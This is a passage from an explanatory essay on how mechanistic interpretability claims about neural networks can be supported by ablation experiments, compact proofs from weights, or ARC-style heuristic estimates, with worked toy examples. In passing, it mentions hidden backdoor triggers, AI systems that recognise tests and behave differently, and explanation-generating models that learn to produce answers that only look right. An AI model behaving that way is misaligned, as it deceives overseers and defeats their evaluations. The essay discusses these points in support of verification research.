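# Proof, experiment and scale as support for claims about how neural networks compute

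## What a claim about a network's mechanism says, and what could support it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by identifying parts of the network and describing what each part does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Some researchers want a proof from the network's parameters that such a description is correct, while others think experiments on the running network are enough. Both groups have to ask how far findings in small networks hold in larger ones.

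### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Its *weights* are the constants in the formula, learned during training and fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate values, which depend on the input. The arithmetic proceeds in stages, called *layers*. In the simplest networks, each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes each sum through a nonlinear function, commonly the rectifier, ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum and its rectifier together form a *unit*.

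The transformer, the usual design for language models, has more parts. It first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability tools for non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, and the layers then add more vectors to it. Elhage and colleagues define the *residual stream* at a token's position as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This sum may be a few hundred numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one.

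Attention layers and MLP layers take turns adding to the residual stream. An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel, each of which copies information from the residual stream at some positions into the residual stream at others. A head adds the vector W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j at position i, where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from (the A part) is cleanly separable from what it copies (the W part). An *MLP*, or multilayer perceptron, is a small, simple network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Logits are the logarithms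 of unnormalised probabilities, although the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as the unnormalised probabilities themselves.

The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can delete one head by leaving out its term. This is an *ablation*, the most common experiment in the field. The researcher removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and measures how the output changes.

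### Four assertions in one sentence

A behavioural claim describes which outputs follow from which inputs, while a *mechanistic claim* describes the internal steps that lead from one to the other. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical outputs may compute them in quite different ways, one from robust features of the input and the other from a brittle shortcut. A test score will not distinguish the two models until the shortcut fails in use. The steps can also differ from those a person would use. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums with carries, but the transformer had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only afterwards.

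A single sentence about a network's mechanism often contains several claims. An invented but typical example is "These five heads find the earlier mention of a name and copy it." This implies that the heads are involved, so that disturbing them changes the output, which an ablation can show. It may also imply that the heads are sufficient, which a researcher can test by ablating the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives. The words "find" and "copy" describe a particular algorithm, so supporting them requires ruling out other algorithms that would produce the same experimental results. Most readers will also assume that the sentence holds for other models, but an experiment on one model gives no direct evidence about others. Elhage and colleagues were careful about this. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 had 96 layers, and left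 larger models to a later paper.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 papers. They sorted the evidence by what it can establish: a correlation, the average effect of an intervention, or what would have happened on one particular input if something inside the network had been different. Roughly half of the claims could be read as saying more than their methods support. A typical mistake is to write "the circuit" (a *circuit* is a subset of components that carries out a behaviour) when the experiment found one circuit and did not look for others. This count depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and the annotators attribute the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

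Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, are harsher. They argue that papers report the effect of an ablation but omit the assumptions under which that effect would single out the proposed mechanism. For an experiment that swaps activations, one such assumption is that the swap does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. Eight of the ten papers they read wholly or partly relied on a good test score instead of arguing that the effect identifies the mechanism. Lin and Liu chose the ten by hand, a single coder judged them, and a follow-up on thirty papers used titles and abstracts, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole, though the logical point does not depend on them.

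### Two networks that return the larger of two numbers

An example small enough to check by hand illustrates the differences. Suppose two networks each take two numbers, a and b, and return the larger.

The first computes a + ReLU(b − a), which is a plus the amount, if any, by which b exceeds it. The second computes ½[a + b + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)], which is half the total of a, b and the gap between them. Both follow from identities that Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, uses as building blocks for larger networks. The table gives their outputs before and after ablating the unit ReLU(b − a). The average in the third row is over the two inputs shown.

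| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 5, intact | 5 | 5 |
| a = 2, b = 5, unit removed | 2 | 3.5 |
| a = 2, b = 5, unit set to its average, 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| a = 5, b = 2, intact | 5 | 5 |
| a = 5, b = 2, unit removed | 5 | 5 |

The two networks' formulas agree on every input, so in exact arithmetic testing more pairs would not distinguish them. Removing the unit does. Without it, the first network outputs a, and the second outputs the average of a and b when b is the larger. This shows that the unit is involved in both networks but contributes differently to each.

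The same ablation can mislead, though. When a is the larger number, the unit already outputs 0, so an experimenter who tested only such pairs would conclude that the unit does nothing. The result also depends on the type of ablation. Setting the unit to its average output makes the first network return 3.5, the same value the second network returned when the unit was removed.

The result also doesn't establish which algorithm the first network runs. A third network could compute a − ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), with a separate unit for each of the three rectified terms. It finds the smaller number (a minus the first unit) and then adds the gap (the other two units). If its ReLU(b − a) unit is removed, it returns a on every input, exactly as the first network does. Someone who ablated only that unit could not tell whether a network starts from a and adds any amount by which b exceeds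 it, or finds the smaller number and adds the gap. Inspecting the wiring settles the matter in a network this small, but a language model has far too much wiring for that.

The proof has two cases. If b is at least a, then ReLU(b − a) is b − a and ReLU(a − b) is 0, so the first network gives a + (b − a) = b and the second gives ((a + b) + (b − a))/2 = b. If a is larger, ReLU(b − a) is 0 and ReLU(a − b) is a − b, and both networks give a. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of sampling could do. But its conclusion, that both networks return the maximum, is only about behaviour. The mechanism appears only in the steps of the proof. A theorem about the mechanism has to include a claim about it, for instance that the first network without its ReLU(b − a) unit returns a on every input, which is just as easy to prove.

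The proof also concerns real numbers, but computers round. With a = 1 and b = −10²⁰ in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0, because adding 1 to a number of that size leaves it unchanged after rounding. So behaviour on well-chosen inputs can still be evidence about the algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that the unusual cases in which a system fails can be characteristic of one algorithm and not another.

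### Theorems about weights, about training and about architectures

People who ask for "proof" may mean quite different kinds of theorem. One kind is about a specific list of weights, so if the developers retrain the network, they need a new proof. The two-case argument is of this kind, and so are the results in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which proves lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers.

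A theorem about what training produces would show which mechanism results from given data, a given architecture and a given training procedure. For the toy case, it might state that gradient descent (the standard method of gradually adjusting weights to reduce error) arrives with high probability at the first network when it starts from small random weights and trains on pairs from a given distribution. The theorem would also cover networks that nobody has trained yet.

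Other theorems are about which functions an architecture can express, whatever its weights. The standard test case is computing the maximum of n numbers. Taking maxima in pairs, then maxima of the results, and so on, requires about log₂ n hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and Hertrich and three co-authors conjectured that no shallower network could compute the maximum. Researchers then found a network with two hidden layers that works for five numbers, and computer searches soon extended this to twelve. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers are enough for any n. An earlier theorem shows that one hidden layer is not enough even for three numbers.

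Such results bear on mechanistic claims mostly by ruling some out. If a network with a single hidden layer appears to return the largest of three numbers, it must be wrong on some input, so any account on which it computes the exact maximum is false. Proofs that a network can compute a function are much less useful to an interpreter. Myrisiotis gives an explicit two-layer network for six numbers, with 17 units in its first hidden layer and 41 in its second, organised around the symmetries of a hexagon. The tournament computes the same maximum in three layers. Both designs would fit inside a sufficiently wide three-layer network trained on six numbers, but this is no evidence of which of them, if either, the trained network uses.

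### Why the question arises for networks and hardly for brains

A proof about how a neural network computes can take the network's weights as premises, because they are all stored in a file. Nobody could write down the equivalent premises for the brain, so neuroscientists aren't asked to prove an account of memory from its wiring. Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight exactly, run the same input twice with the same result, and overwrite any activation during the run. Sharkey and colleagues note that biological systems do not allow this level of access and control. Barez and colleagues note that people who use a model through a company's service usually cannot see or change its activations.

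Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether interpretability is a natural science, like biology, or a formal one, like algebra. They answer that it is a natural science, although the networks it studies are artificial and, as mathematical functions, formal. Researchers mainly want to know why a network generalises as it does. They cannot learn this from a complete list of weights, so they conjecture hidden variables and test for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. On this account, interpretability differs from physics in using observation to understand a mathematical object.

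That is a fair description of what most people in the field do, but it is a weaker reason for doing without proofs, since it rests on what researchers happen to be interested in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) add in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, that explanatory theories can be falsified but never proved true. This rule is sound for theories about planets and cells, but it fits less well when the object is a formula. For example, the statement that the first network returns a without its ReLU(b − a) unit is explanatory, and it has a one-line proof. Their own opening example, in which two teams studying the same algorithmic task gave explanations of the same model that each looked valid but described contradictory mechanisms, suggests that more proof would be welcome. The companion paper itself recommends compact proofs as a promising way to grade explanations.

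Researchers have developed five views on what counts as support for a mechanistic claim. The first is that a claim is supported when it yields a compact proof, from the weights, of how well the network performs, where "compact" means much shorter than a check of every input. The second accepts an estimate of the network's behaviour instead of a proof, but the researcher must still deduce it from the weights without generalising from sampled outputs. The third is that a claim remains incomplete until a theory explains why training produces that mechanism. The fourth is that interventions are enough, including interchange interventions, which swap in an activation from another input. Causal abstraction formally defines when the results of these interventions match a simple algorithm. The fifth, which Joshi and colleagues discuss as the pragmatic position of Neel Nanda and co-authors, judges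 interpretability by whether it helps people predict and control full-size models on well-chosen tasks.

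## The view that claims should be proved from the weights

An experiment on a network covers only the inputs somebody tried, whereas a proof from the weights covers every input in its scope. The argument that such proofs also support claims about mechanisms rests on a further premise, that a wrong explanation cannot yield a short proof of a good performance bound. Running the network on every possible input already proves how well it performs, but that proof is enormously long. To shorten it, a researcher has to treat many inputs alike, which works only if the researcher is right about what the network responds to and what it ignores.

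Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Gross had earlier worked in software verification, on the encryption code behind secure web connections. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), he said that the project began as an attempt to get guarantees about networks and became a way of measuring explanations because the guarantees were so hard to get. He called finding reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network.

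### Guarantees, and grades that are hard to fake

The wish for guarantees predates this project and is more widely shared. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot show an AI system to be safe. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to find for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Testers also miss problems that no attacker planted. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Anyone who relies on tests must also assume that the inputs in use will resemble the test inputs, which is a poor assumption about a system that can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

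Their alternative has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound on the chance of failure and a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and they want level 8 or above.

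This programme supports proof in general more than it supports proof of mechanistic claims. Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof that the system's effects are safe, and their scheme would still work "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". They add that people need not follow a formal proof, provided they understand the few hundred lines of code that check it. They treat interpretability as one possible aid, for instance for turning what a network has learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify. A billion-line proof of safety would satisfy them, but it might not answer any questions about how the network computes.

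Gross proposes a different use for proofs, which is to check explanations produced by AI. After OpenAI had one language model describe the neurons in another, Gross asked how far anyone should trust the descriptions. A system optimised to give plausible explanations may learn to give ones that only look right. If it has to output a proof instead, people can grade the proof by how short it is and how good a bound it gives, both of which are hard to fake. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross asked what people would need in order to trust an automated search for explanations if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, and answered that they would need formal proof. In slides for a later talk, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the group called such proofs the "highest standard of trustworthiness" for an explanation.

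### A network that picks the largest of four numbers

Engineers have formally verified very few large programs, and none comparable to a large transformer. So Gross and colleagues chose about the simplest transformer that can perform a task, to test whether formal reasoning about a trained network can take less computation than trying every input.

The network receives four tokens, each a whole number from 0 to 63, and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to test them all and measure the accuracy exactly. The network has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP, and a residual stream 32 numbers long. The researchers trained it on 384,000 random sequences, under 2.5% of the total. They repeated the training from 151 random starting points (*seeds*), and the networks were right on 99.92% of all sequences on average.

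The network outputs its answer at the last position, where the logits are the sum of two contributions. The larger comes from the attention head, which takes a weighted average of what it copies from each of the four tokens. The smaller comes from the last token without passing through the head. Explaining the network therefore requires describing how the head distributes its attention and what it copies.

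The attention turned out to depend almost entirely on the size of the token being attended to. Each token's score rises by about 1.24 when the token goes up by 1. The network exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to 1, so each increase of 1 multiplies a token's share of attention by e^1.24, or about 3.4. On the sequence 12, 50, 49, 3, the 50 would get roughly 77% of the attention and the 49 nearly all the rest. With 45 in place of 49, the 50 would get more than 99%.

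The scores for all pairs of last token and attended token form a 64-by-64 table. If only the attended token's size mattered, this table would have *rank one*, meaning it would be a single column multiplied by a single row. The table is very close to rank one. A standard method of splitting it into rank-one pieces of decreasing importance gives the first piece a weight of about 7,800 and the second a weight of 13.

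The head's copying is just as simple. Attending to a token raises that token's own logit more than any other, at least for tokens from about 7 up. The exceptions among smaller tokens hardly affect the accuracy, because only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of them. Token positions and the direct contribution matter little. Deleting the part of the attention scores that depends on position changed the average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

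All this is ordinary interpretability, done by inspecting matrices and ablating components, and the researchers did it before they proved anything.

### The theorem and its two-part proof

Every theorem in the study has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b.

Here t is an input sequence, l the right answer, M(t) the network's output and f a score for that output. E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs. In this study f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all sequences are equally likely, so the theorem is that the network's accuracy is at least b.

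The proof has two parts. One is a program, C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that for any weights this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The researchers work out Q once, on paper. They then run C on a particular network, and the record of that run completes the proof for that network. Since Q is short by comparison, they measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. They don't count time spent studying the network to design C, because they are measuring the work needed to check the proof rather than to find it.

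At one extreme, C could return 0 without looking at the weights, which is valid but useless. At the other, it could run the network on all 16.8 million sequences and return the exact accuracy. Both proofs are trivial. Someone with no understanding of the network could also run it on a fraction of the sequences, such as half, and certify about that fraction of the accuracy. A proof reflects some understanding to the extent that it certifies more accuracy than this for the same amount of work.

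Gross pointed out to Filan that the compression applies to the record of running the network on every input, not to the network itself. So a description with more parts than the original network may allow a shorter proof, if only a few of the parts matter on any given input.

Between the extremes, C relies on an explanation for some parts of the network and has to allow for the rest. The researchers call their way of doing this *pessimal ablation*. Suppose the explained parts put the right answer 3 logits ahead of its nearest rival, and the unexplained parts could shift this lead by anything from −4 to +4. In an ordinary ablation, an experimenter would set the shift to zero or to its average and find that the network still gets the answer right. In a pessimal ablation the shift is −4, which puts the rival ahead, so the input does not count towards the certified accuracy even if the real shift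 is +1. Pessimal ablation can make a good explanation look much worse than it is, but it prevents an explanation from looking better than it is because the omitted parts happen to be harmless at the values chosen, which can happen in an ordinary ablation.

### What each proof costs and certifies

The study used 102 ways of building C: brute force, a "cubic" proof whose operation count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and 100 variants that need even fewer operations. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of these methods, with operation counts rounded to powers of two. The last column is explained below.

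| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Best sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same without one bookkeeping step | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with a low-rank attention table | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on a fact about weighted averages that Gross and colleagues describe as a kind of convexity.

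The obvious way to bound a weighted average is by its worst member. Here that is useless, because if all the attention went to a wrong token the network would answer wrongly, and the certified accuracy would be zero. The proof has to use the weights that the network can really assign. Take a sequence whose largest token and last token are fixed, and let the two other positions hold tokens x and y. Pick some wrong answer. Let v_x be how far copying x raises that answer's logit above the right one's, let w_x be the attention weight of x before scaling, and define v_y and w_y in the same way. The head's net push towards the wrong answer is

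(C₀ + w_x v_x + w_y v_y) / (D₀ + w_x + w_y),

where C₀ and D₀ collect the terms from the two fixed tokens. Now suppose that n of the two free positions hold x and the others hold y. The push becomes

(C₀ + n w_x v_x + (2 − n) w_y v_y) / (D₀ + n w_x + (2 − n) w_y).

This is a ratio of two linear functions of n with a denominator that is always positive, so it either never falls or never rises as n goes from 0 to 2. Its value for the mixed sequence (n = 1) therefore lies between its values for the two pure sequences (n = 0 and n = 2). If the push towards the wrong answer is too weak to produce that answer in either pure sequence, it is also too weak in the mixed one.

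So if the network answers 50 on both 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20, it must also answer 50 on 10, 30, 50, 20. The effects of position complicate this, and the researchers handle them separately by assuming the worst case. The program only has to check sequences with at most three distinct tokens, which are the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, such triples, and the program can look up most of what it needs for each in tables computed once. The bound falls short of the true accuracy partly because the proof counts a mixed sequence as right only when the network is right on all the pure sequences used to infer its answer.

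This proof uses very little of the mechanism. Gross told Filan that it needs only the insight that attention to one token produces the right answer. The proof treats everything else as error and does not use the smooth rise of attention with size or the near-rank-one table.

The sub-cubic proofs need those facts because checking every triple would take too much computation. Since attention falls off so steeply, tokens well below the maximum get very little of it. A researcher can therefore assume the worst case for what all of those tokens copy at once, and the right answer often still scores highest. This fails when the second-largest token is close to the largest, and the researchers count those sequences as wrong. Given its true accuracy, the network must get most of them right, so counting them as wrong explains part of the drop to 0.702.

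Another part of the slack comes from minimizing terms separately when they share a variable. Suppose that y can be −1 or 1. The lowest possible value of y + (−y) is 0, but adding the lowest values of the two terms gives −2, because this treats y as −1 in the first term and 1 in the second. The proofs that need less computation contain many sums like this. When one term depends mainly on the shared variable, the researchers first move its average into the other term, which removes most of this slack. Without this step, the certified accuracy of the best sub-cubic proof falls by half, to 0.349, with about the same amount of computation.

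### Do shorter proofs contain more understanding?

To test the link between proof length and understanding, the researchers needed a measure of understanding separate from proof length. They counted a proof's *unexplained dimensions*, the numbers someone would still have to measure even if the explanation's assumptions about structure were all correct. The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 logits to measure on each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof reduces the network to three 64-by-64 tables and two 64-by-4 tables, which have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2¹⁴.

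Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This is only modest evidence, because proof length and the number of unexplained dimensions both depend on how many cases the proof goes through, so some of the correlation is nearly built in. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the relationship can also reverse. Using a low-rank attention table halves the number of unexplained dimensions, to the nearest power of two, but makes the proof slightly longer.

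The study has better evidence on whether more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Some of the sub-cubic proofs treat the attention table as exactly rank one. This is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, so the researchers could hold the proof strategy fixed and compare networks. The closer a network's table was to rank one, the more accuracy they could certify. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. The effect was small, since being one standard deviation closer to rank one than average was associated with a gain of between two and three percentage points.

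Across all the strategies together, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more of the mechanism give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Using more of the explanation allows a shorter proof, but each simplification discards some detail about the network, and the proof must assume the worst case for every discarded detail. A low bound from a very short proof therefore doesn't show that the explanation is bad, and the fair comparison is with other proofs of similar length.

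The proofs also applied to other networks, with nothing new to prove for each of the 151 seeds, because Q holds for any weights. The researchers then trained 604 more networks on longer sequences, some with a vocabulary of 128. The cubic proof certified average accuracies of 94.1% for finding the largest of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. Brute force on twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. For these longer tasks, the researchers could only estimate the true accuracy by sampling. Their estimate for twenty numbers was 99.5%, about eleven points higher than the accuracy they could prove. All the networks had the same one-layer design, however, so the results are evidence about longer inputs but not about larger models.

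### What is proved and what is inferred

The theorem is a bound on accuracy, so, like the two-case proof about the toy networks, it concerns only behaviour. It does not include the claim that the head attends to the largest token and copies it. In discussing related work, Gross and colleagues write, "we formally prove that a transformer implements an algorithm". If "algorithm" means a way of computing the answer, not just the answer itself, this claim goes beyond their theorems.

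The evidence for the mechanism is that a short proof exists. The proof works because the explained parts are enough to produce the right answer on most inputs, whatever the unexplained parts do within their bounds. If the explanation had been that the head attends to the *smallest* token, the explained parts would have favoured the wrong answer, and the proof would not have given a useful bound. So the proof rules out explanations that get the important quantities wrong.

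A short proof doesn't rule out every wrong account of the steps. The network described earlier, which computes a − ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), finds the smaller of two numbers and then adds the gap. Someone who believed that it starts from a and adds any amount by which b exceeds a could still cancel the two middle terms and prove a perfect bound in one line. The premise that wrong explanations give no short proofs holds for explanations that are wrong about what the parts contribute to the output, but it can fail when two descriptions of the steps agree about those contributions. A researcher could get closer to verifying the steps by proving a different theorem, such as a bound on how much attention goes to the largest token. Some of the sub-cubic calculations already involve limits on such internal quantities, but the main results are about accuracy.

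The proof does not yet cover rounding errors either. The researchers think that existing methods could handle them, and leave this for later.

Testing a network on random inputs is much easier than proving a claim about it, and for average accuracy on this task it is hard to improve on. A million random sequences would take seconds to run and would give a lower limit within 0.3 percentage points of the observed accuracy, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the true figure was below that limit. Filan suggested that proofs matter when a small, hard-to-find set of inputs causes very bad behaviour, and Gross agreed that covering every edge case is one reason to want them. The sequences made up only of tokens below 7, where the copying is unreliable, are a harmless example of such a set, and a random test of a thousand sequences would probably include none of them.

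An accuracy bound is an odd tool for this purpose, since a bound of 0.9531 allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers. But the proof contains more information than the bound, because C goes through the inputs in groups and takes the worst case in each, and its record shows which groups are safe. The same calculation can also bound accuracy on a distribution in which the dangerous inputs count for much more, although Gross warned that such bounds might be much worse.

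### Using proofs to grade explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi see compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations that researchers have found by other means. On their account, someone turns an explanation E of a network with weights θ into a verifier program V(θ, E), which computes a worst-case bound on the network's performance. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and less computation indicates a simpler one. One explanation is better than another if it gives a tighter bound with the same amount of computation, or the same bound with less. If one gives a tighter bound but the other needs less computation, neither is better overall.

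The complete record of a network's arithmetic on an input, which they call the straightforward explanation, shows why both accuracy and proof length need to be measured. This record is accurate in every detail, traces causes step by step and makes testable predictions, so it meets their criteria for a valid mechanistic explanation. Yet nobody would learn much from it. Measuring accuracy alone would not expose this problem, but measuring proof length does, because the proof built on the record is a long, brute-force one.

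How well a proof measures the quality of an explanation depends on how much the result reflects the explanation rather than the prover's skill. The bookkeeping step that raised a bound from 0.349 to 0.702 left the count of unexplained dimensions about the same. The step relied on knowing that some components hardly vary, but a less ingenious mathematician with the same knowledge might have missed it and obtained a bound about half as high. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore good evidence for an explanation, while a loose one may reflect a bad explanation or a clumsy proof. The researchers faced this ambiguity when they could not find a low-compute bound for the copying part of the network without multiplying out its matrices. They suspect, but could not show, that this is because they do not fully understand how it copies.

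The scheme also works only if someone can build a verifier that returns more than a trivial bound. Researchers have built such verifiers for the networks behind the contradictory explanations that open Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, but those networks are also small. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call informative bounds an open problem for much larger models, where worst-case errors compound from one component to the next.

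## The view that structured estimates can replace proofs

In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC is a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. It had supported the research on compact proofs, and it bases this conclusion partly on the results of that research. The worst-case allowances that loosened the bounds for the largest-of-four network have to cover every way a network's parts might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

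ARC also considers sampling too weak, because running the network on random inputs and averaging the results will probably miss very rare failures. ARC instead proposes a *mechanistic estimate*, which is a best guess at a quantity such as the network's accuracy. A researcher or a program deduces this estimate from the weights, without generalising from sampled outputs. On this view, explaining why a network performs well means producing a good mechanistic estimate of its performance.

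### Assuming no connection until someone finds one

Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but this is hard to prove because a proof would have to rule out every pattern that might make some digits more common than others. It is much easier to argue informally that, since no such pattern is known, the best guess is one in ten. ARC reasons about networks in the same way. It presumes that quantities are independent unless someone has found a connection between them, and calls the result a *heuristic explanation*.

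*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) shows how much independence can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling outputs and counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in all.

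In that example the analyst knows that the conditions are independent. With a real network, ARC would often have to assume this, and could be badly wrong. If the third condition always held when the second did, the chance of a catastrophe would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher. ARC accepts that its explanations are open to revision in this way, and hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make them reliable. This is much weaker than the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

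Interpretability researchers already make such presumptions without stating them. When they find that an early neuron for detecting curves feeds a later one, they assume, as a proof could not, that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network cancels the early neuron's effect. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of several numbers. The explanation roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

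### Counting the bits of surprise

A best guess can be right by luck, so ARC uses *surprise accounting* to tell good explanations from lucky ones. This method adds the surprise in the explanation itself, from every check that happened to come out right, to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour once the explanation is known. Surprise is measured in bits, and an event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise.

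ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible input combinations could have given either output, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the 256 results are less surprising, and the total, including the 1 bit of explanation, falls to about 107 bits.

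The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Checking this takes 23 bits: 1 for the last gate, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Nothing surprising is left, since a statement or its negation must be true. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and negated it to make the bottom half, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

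ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the trained network. If training in effect picked out one candidate in 2⁴⁰, it applied 40 bits of optimisation, and an explanation with a total surprise of 40 bits is a full one. Compact proofs are graded on length and tightness, which have no common unit, but the corresponding parts of surprise accounting are both in bits and can be added. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorised facts as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

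### The matching sampling principle

ARC's other, more practical test compares mechanistic estimators with sampling. Sampling gets more accurate with more computation, because its average squared error is proportional to 1/N for N samples. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, given suitable advice about the network's structure. ARC conjectures only a match because some computations may have no structure to exploit, but it expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks in practice.

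Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, point out that this bold claim would apply to two chess-playing networks. Someone could estimate how often one beats the other by reasoning about the rules and the strategies, without having them play. Their intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly.

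The advice need not be understandable to people. Neyman and colleagues expect it to be written in a formal language, and possibly to be as long and as hard to read as the network itself. An algorithm would then turn it into an estimate. Their goal is "full, algorithmic understanding", whereas most interpretability researchers seek "partial, human understanding". Success would show that a person or program had captured enough of the mechanism to account for the network's behaviour, but it might not produce a readable description such as "these heads find the earlier name and copy it".

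### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026, during a dispute over whether interpretability should aim for full explanations or practical uses, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks offered as test cases for anyone who wants full explanations. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and one family finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest network in this family that ARC discusses has ten parameters and takes two numbers, so it only has to find the position of the smaller one. When the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong, an error rate that can be calculated from the weights.

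The network is *recurrent*, which means that it reads the numbers one at a time and updates a few stored values after each. Here it stores two. Rescaling these values, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the output the same and makes their input weights exactly +1 and −1. After the first number, the stored values are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, they are

A = ReLU(x₁ − p ReLU(x₀) + q ReLU(−x₀)),

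B = ReLU(−x₁ + r ReLU(x₀) − s ReLU(−x₀)).

The constants p, q, r and s are the sizes of the four weights that connect the old stored values to the new ones. In the trained network, p and s are at most 1, while q and r are at least 1. The output depends on Δ = βB − αA, where α and β are positive sums of output weights. The network picks the second number if Δ is positive and the first if it is negative.

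Suppose x₀ is positive. Then A is ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and B is ReLU(rx₀ − x₁), which leaves three cases:

| Second number | Stored values above 0 | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
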